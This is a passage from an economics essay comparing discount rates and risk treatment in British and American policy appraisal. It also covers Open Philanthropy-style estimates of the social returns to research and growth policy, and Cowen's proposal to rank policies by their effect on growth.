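The size of the premium is also a compromise between economic theory, which supports about 0.5% for the average public project when rare disasters are included, and market returns, which suggest 1.9%. Freeman and Groom put the average project's beta at 0.4 to 0.5. A proportional gain has a beta of 1, so if the premium rises in line with beta, a growth policy should have a premium of about 2%. That would lower the weight on a proportional gain in year 100 from 34% to 13%. But Freeman and Groom advise against adjusting the rate project by project without good evidence, and evidence on the betas of British public projects is poor.

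Freeman and Groom make an exception for what they call social insurance, such as preparing for pandemics. They recommend a premium of −0.5% and a starting discount rate of only 1.5% for these projects, because the benefits are largest when society is in trouble.

Our running example is a policy that costs 1% of one year's consumption and adds 0.1 percentage points to growth. At the discount rates recommended in Britain, its gains over 125 years are worth about 3.4 years of consumption if it is certain to work and its effect is permanent, so it needs a 0.3% chance of working to cover its cost. If there is a 2% chance each year that the whole gain disappears, the gains are worth 0.9 years of consumption and the required chance rises to 1.1%. An analyst who counted that 2% twice, in both the benefits and the discount rate, would require a 2.8% chance.

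Freeman and Groom, who reviewed the official method, would not rely on this calculation for a real growth policy. They think transformational projects, which "may even affect the growth rate of the economy itself", are too complex for a standard rate. For these projects, and for any effects more than 125 years away, they recommend explicit welfare analysis, much like Dietz and Hepburn's comparison of whole paths. The official method is therefore least suited to the policies whose long-run effects could matter most.

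### The United States returns to 3% and 7%

US agencies analyse new regulations under Circular A-4, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, by EDGI, a group that campaigns for environmental data, describes the Biden administration's 2023 revision of the circular. The revision replaced two discount rates, 3% for effects on consumption and 7% for effects on investment, with a single rate of 2%. President Trump's Executive Order 14192 then directed OMB to revoke the revision and restore the 2003 version.

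The 2% was an estimate of what people can earn without taking risks. OMB's *Circular A-94 Appendix D* (2023), which accompanied similar guidance on public spending, based its risk-free rate on the average inflation-adjusted return on long-term government debt over thirty years. For distant effects, OMB simulated 100,000 possible paths for the rate and averaged the discount factors, as Weitzman had recommended. The resulting rate stayed at 2.0% until 2079 and fell to 1.1% by 2164.

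The restored circular has no such schedule. Agencies may test a lower rate when a rule has important effects on later generations, but they are still expected to report results at 3% and 7%. At 7%, a dollar received in 100 years is worth about a tenth of a cent today.

The circular's 7% rate also includes an unspecified allowance for risk, because it is an estimate of the average pre-tax return on private capital, and investors demand part of that return as payment for risk. For the most expensive rules, agencies are also supposed to estimate the probabilities of different costs and benefits. Doing both can be consistent, because the market premium covers systematic risk and the probabilities cover whether the rule works. But an agency counts the same risk twice if it also chooses cautious forecasts of the benefits because the economy might do badly.

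The US government still uses low discount rates for cost-effectiveness analysis, which looks for the cheapest way to achieve a given result. For 2026, OMB (2026) sets real rates of 1.1% for three-year projects and 2.0% for projects of twenty or thirty years. Because the result is given, doubt about its value hardly matters, and a rate based on government borrowing costs is enough.

### A rate that moves with growth

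The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) instead simulated many possible futures for the economy and climate in its *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023), and gave each future its own discount rate. For its central calibration, it chose δ = 0.20% and η = 1.24 so that the rate would start near 2%.

If consumption per person grows at 1% a year, the discount rate is 0.20% + 1.24 × 1%, or 1.44%; if it grows at 3%, the rate is 3.92%. A dollar of damage a century away is worth 24 cents today in the slow-growing future and 2 cents in the fast-growing one. The EPA discounted the damages in each future before averaging them, and arrived at about $190 for a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020.

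Uncertainty about growth affects this calculation in two ways. Growth changes how much damage warming does, because a larger economy has more to lose, and it changes how badly people need each dollar. The method uses the same growth path for both to keep them consistent.

If η is 1.24, the rate on a proportional gain is 0.20% + 0.24g, or just 0.56% when growth is 1.5%. The EPA designed this calibration for climate damage, and the Trump administration has since told agencies not to put a money value on greenhouse gas emissions unless the law requires it. But the calibration would be far more favourable to a growth policy than the British rate or the restored American ones.

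The table gives the weight on a benefit in year 100. For proportional gains, it assumes growth of 1.5% in every row.

| System | Fixed sum | Proportional gain | Where doubt about a project's effects goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK until October 2026 | 0.051 | 0.23 | Expected benefits, plus an unknown part of the 1% risk term |
| UK, as Freeman and Groom recommend | 0.078 | 0.34 | Expected benefits; only systematic risk in the rate |
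| US circular of 2003, at 3% | 0.052 | 0.23 | Forecast benefits |
| US circular of 2003, at 7% | 0.0012 | 0.005 | Forecast benefits, plus a market risk premium in the rate |
| US circular of 2023, since revoked | 0.15 | 0.67 | Forecast benefits |
| EPA calibration of 2023 | 0.13 | 0.58 | Simulated damages; uncertain growth in both |

The choice of appraisal system changes the value of a distant proportional gain by a factor of more than a hundred. An analyst can't learn from any of these systems how likely a growth policy is to work or how long its effects last. For that, we have to look at the work of people who have tried to evaluate growth policies directly.

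### What is extra research worth?

Tom Davidson wrote *Social Returns to Productivity Growth* (2022) to help the grantmaker Open Philanthropy decide whether to fund efforts to speed up growth. It estimates how much a little more research and development today would raise later incomes, with later research held fixed, and how much well-being the extra income would produce.

Davidson uses the average past return to research. That average counts the cost of failed projects, so the estimate already accounts for the chance of success. Because the model uses logarithmic utility, the discount rate needs no separate wealth effect.

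By this estimate, a dollar spent on average research does about 45 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Spending $20 billion on it would do as much good as raising the incomes of 180 million people by 10% for one year. But Open Philanthropy was looking for grants that did about 1,000 times as much good as the same cash gift, which is more than twenty times the return on average research.

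Davidson thought the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. An error of that size would not close the gap, but an unusually good project might, or a campaign that persuaded a government to spend far more on research. The model also leaves out the possibility that new technology makes the world more dangerous.

Matt Clancy, also at Open Philanthropy, examined that possibility in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). His model compares the world as it is with one in which science stops for a year. The pause delays improvements in income and health, but also delays the knowledge that would let someone engineer a deadly pandemic.

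Clancy discounts later effects by 2% a year because each year there is some chance that the world changes so much, for instance through a radically new technology, that the model stops being a useful guide. On average, this limits the forecast to about fifty years. Like Davidson, Clancy values science as a whole, so the estimate includes no separate probability that a given project succeeds.

The estimated returns to science are strongly positive if we set aside the chance that an engineered pandemic ends civilisation. If we include it, the result depends on how much we value the distant future and whose forecasts we trust. In the forecasting tournament that Clancy used, experts put the chance that an engineered pathogen would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 1%, while forecasters with good records on other questions put it at about 0.01%.

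A discount rate can't represent this danger, because faster science changes the probability of the catastrophe. A higher rate would shrink the estimated gain from science, but using the expert forecasts could turn it into a loss.

### Growth in poor countries

Hauke Hillebrandt and John Halstead take a more optimistic view in *Growth and the Case Against Randomista Development* (2020). They argue that research on growth policies, and advocacy for them, would probably do more good in poor and middle-income countries than the programmes supported by "randomistas", a nickname for people who favour aid tested in randomised trials, such as bed nets or cash transfers.

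The argument rests on how large the successes are. Lant Pritchett and colleagues, whose work Hillebrandt and Halstead draw on, estimated that the twenty largest growth accelerations were together worth about $30 trillion in present value, an average of $1.5 trillion each. The estimate counts the extra income only until the next break in a country's growth trend, so it doesn't assume a permanent boost. It also allows for growth that would have drifted back towards the average anyway.

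The stakes are so large that a $15 million campaign would repay its cost if it raised the probability of one such acceleration by only one in 100,000. A dollar also does more good in a poor country. With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar is worth fifty times as much to someone who earns $1,000 a year as to someone who earns $50,000. This helps explain why this argument is more favourable than Davidson's estimate.

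But nobody has measured that one in 100,000 figure. If the true figure is one in a million, the campaign's expected benefit per dollar falls by nine tenths, and no study could detect the difference. The twenty largest accelerations are also successes picked in hindsight, and economists have struggled to explain why most accelerations began. Advocates may take credit for a reform that would have happened anyway, and a mistaken reform could leave people poorer.

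Hillebrandt and Halstead give a good partial answer to this problem. Nobody can run a randomised trial of a country's trade policy, so donors who insist on trials rule out the largest opportunities before looking at them. They estimated that about four person-years of further research would find better opportunities for donors. That is a reason to fund the research, but a government can't choose a policy based on an argument that some unidentified policy is worth supporting.

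### Ranking policies by growth

All of these evaluations estimate the value of growth and compare it with what else the money could buy. Cowen's Principle of Growth ranks policies by their effect on sustainable growth, without making that comparison.

A British official might have to choose between two programmes that cost the same. The first is certain to raise everyone's consumption by 1% for thirty years, with no effect afterwards. The second has a 2% chance of permanently adding 0.1 percentage points to growth. Ranking them by their effect on long-run growth favours the second, because the first has none. At Freeman and Groom's rates, the first is worth 0.24 years of consumption and the second 0.07, so the official would choose the first.

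Cowen could object that the thirty-year programme ranks higher only because the official rate discounts the distant future. Without discounting, and with logarithmic utility, the growth programme overtakes it in year 173 if the gains from growth never disappear. That is within the two hundred years that Cowen's version of the overtaking criterion allows. But if those gains have a 2% chance of disappearing each year, the growth programme's expected total never exceeds 0.05 units of utility, while the thirty-year programme provides about 0.3. The official ranking is then correct even for someone with no pure time preference.

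Ranking policies by their effect on growth also requires estimates that economists don't have. Suppose a typical regression has a standard error of 0.25 points, and we compare independent estimates for a policy that adds 0.1 points to growth and one that adds nothing. The better policy will have the higher estimate only 61% of the time. Standard cost-benefit analysis can still use what we know with more confidence, such as construction costs, travel times and lives saved.

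Cost-benefit analysis also counts some benefits that a growth ranking would miss. Freeman and Groom would give a pound about 2.4 times as much weight when it goes to someone with half the income, whereas Cowen would redistribute only as far as doing so helps growth. Pandemic protection may add nothing to growth in a decade without a pandemic. Cowen can include it because he asks for sustainable growth, but to decide how much to spend on it, he would need to estimate the probability and cost of a pandemic, as cost-benefit analysis already does.

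However, the standard method has its own bias. When nobody can estimate a policy's effect on growth, analysts usually leave it out, as the World Bank did for the dam in Laos. This amounts to assuming the effect is zero, which is reasonable for a bridge but may omit most of the expected benefit of a research programme.
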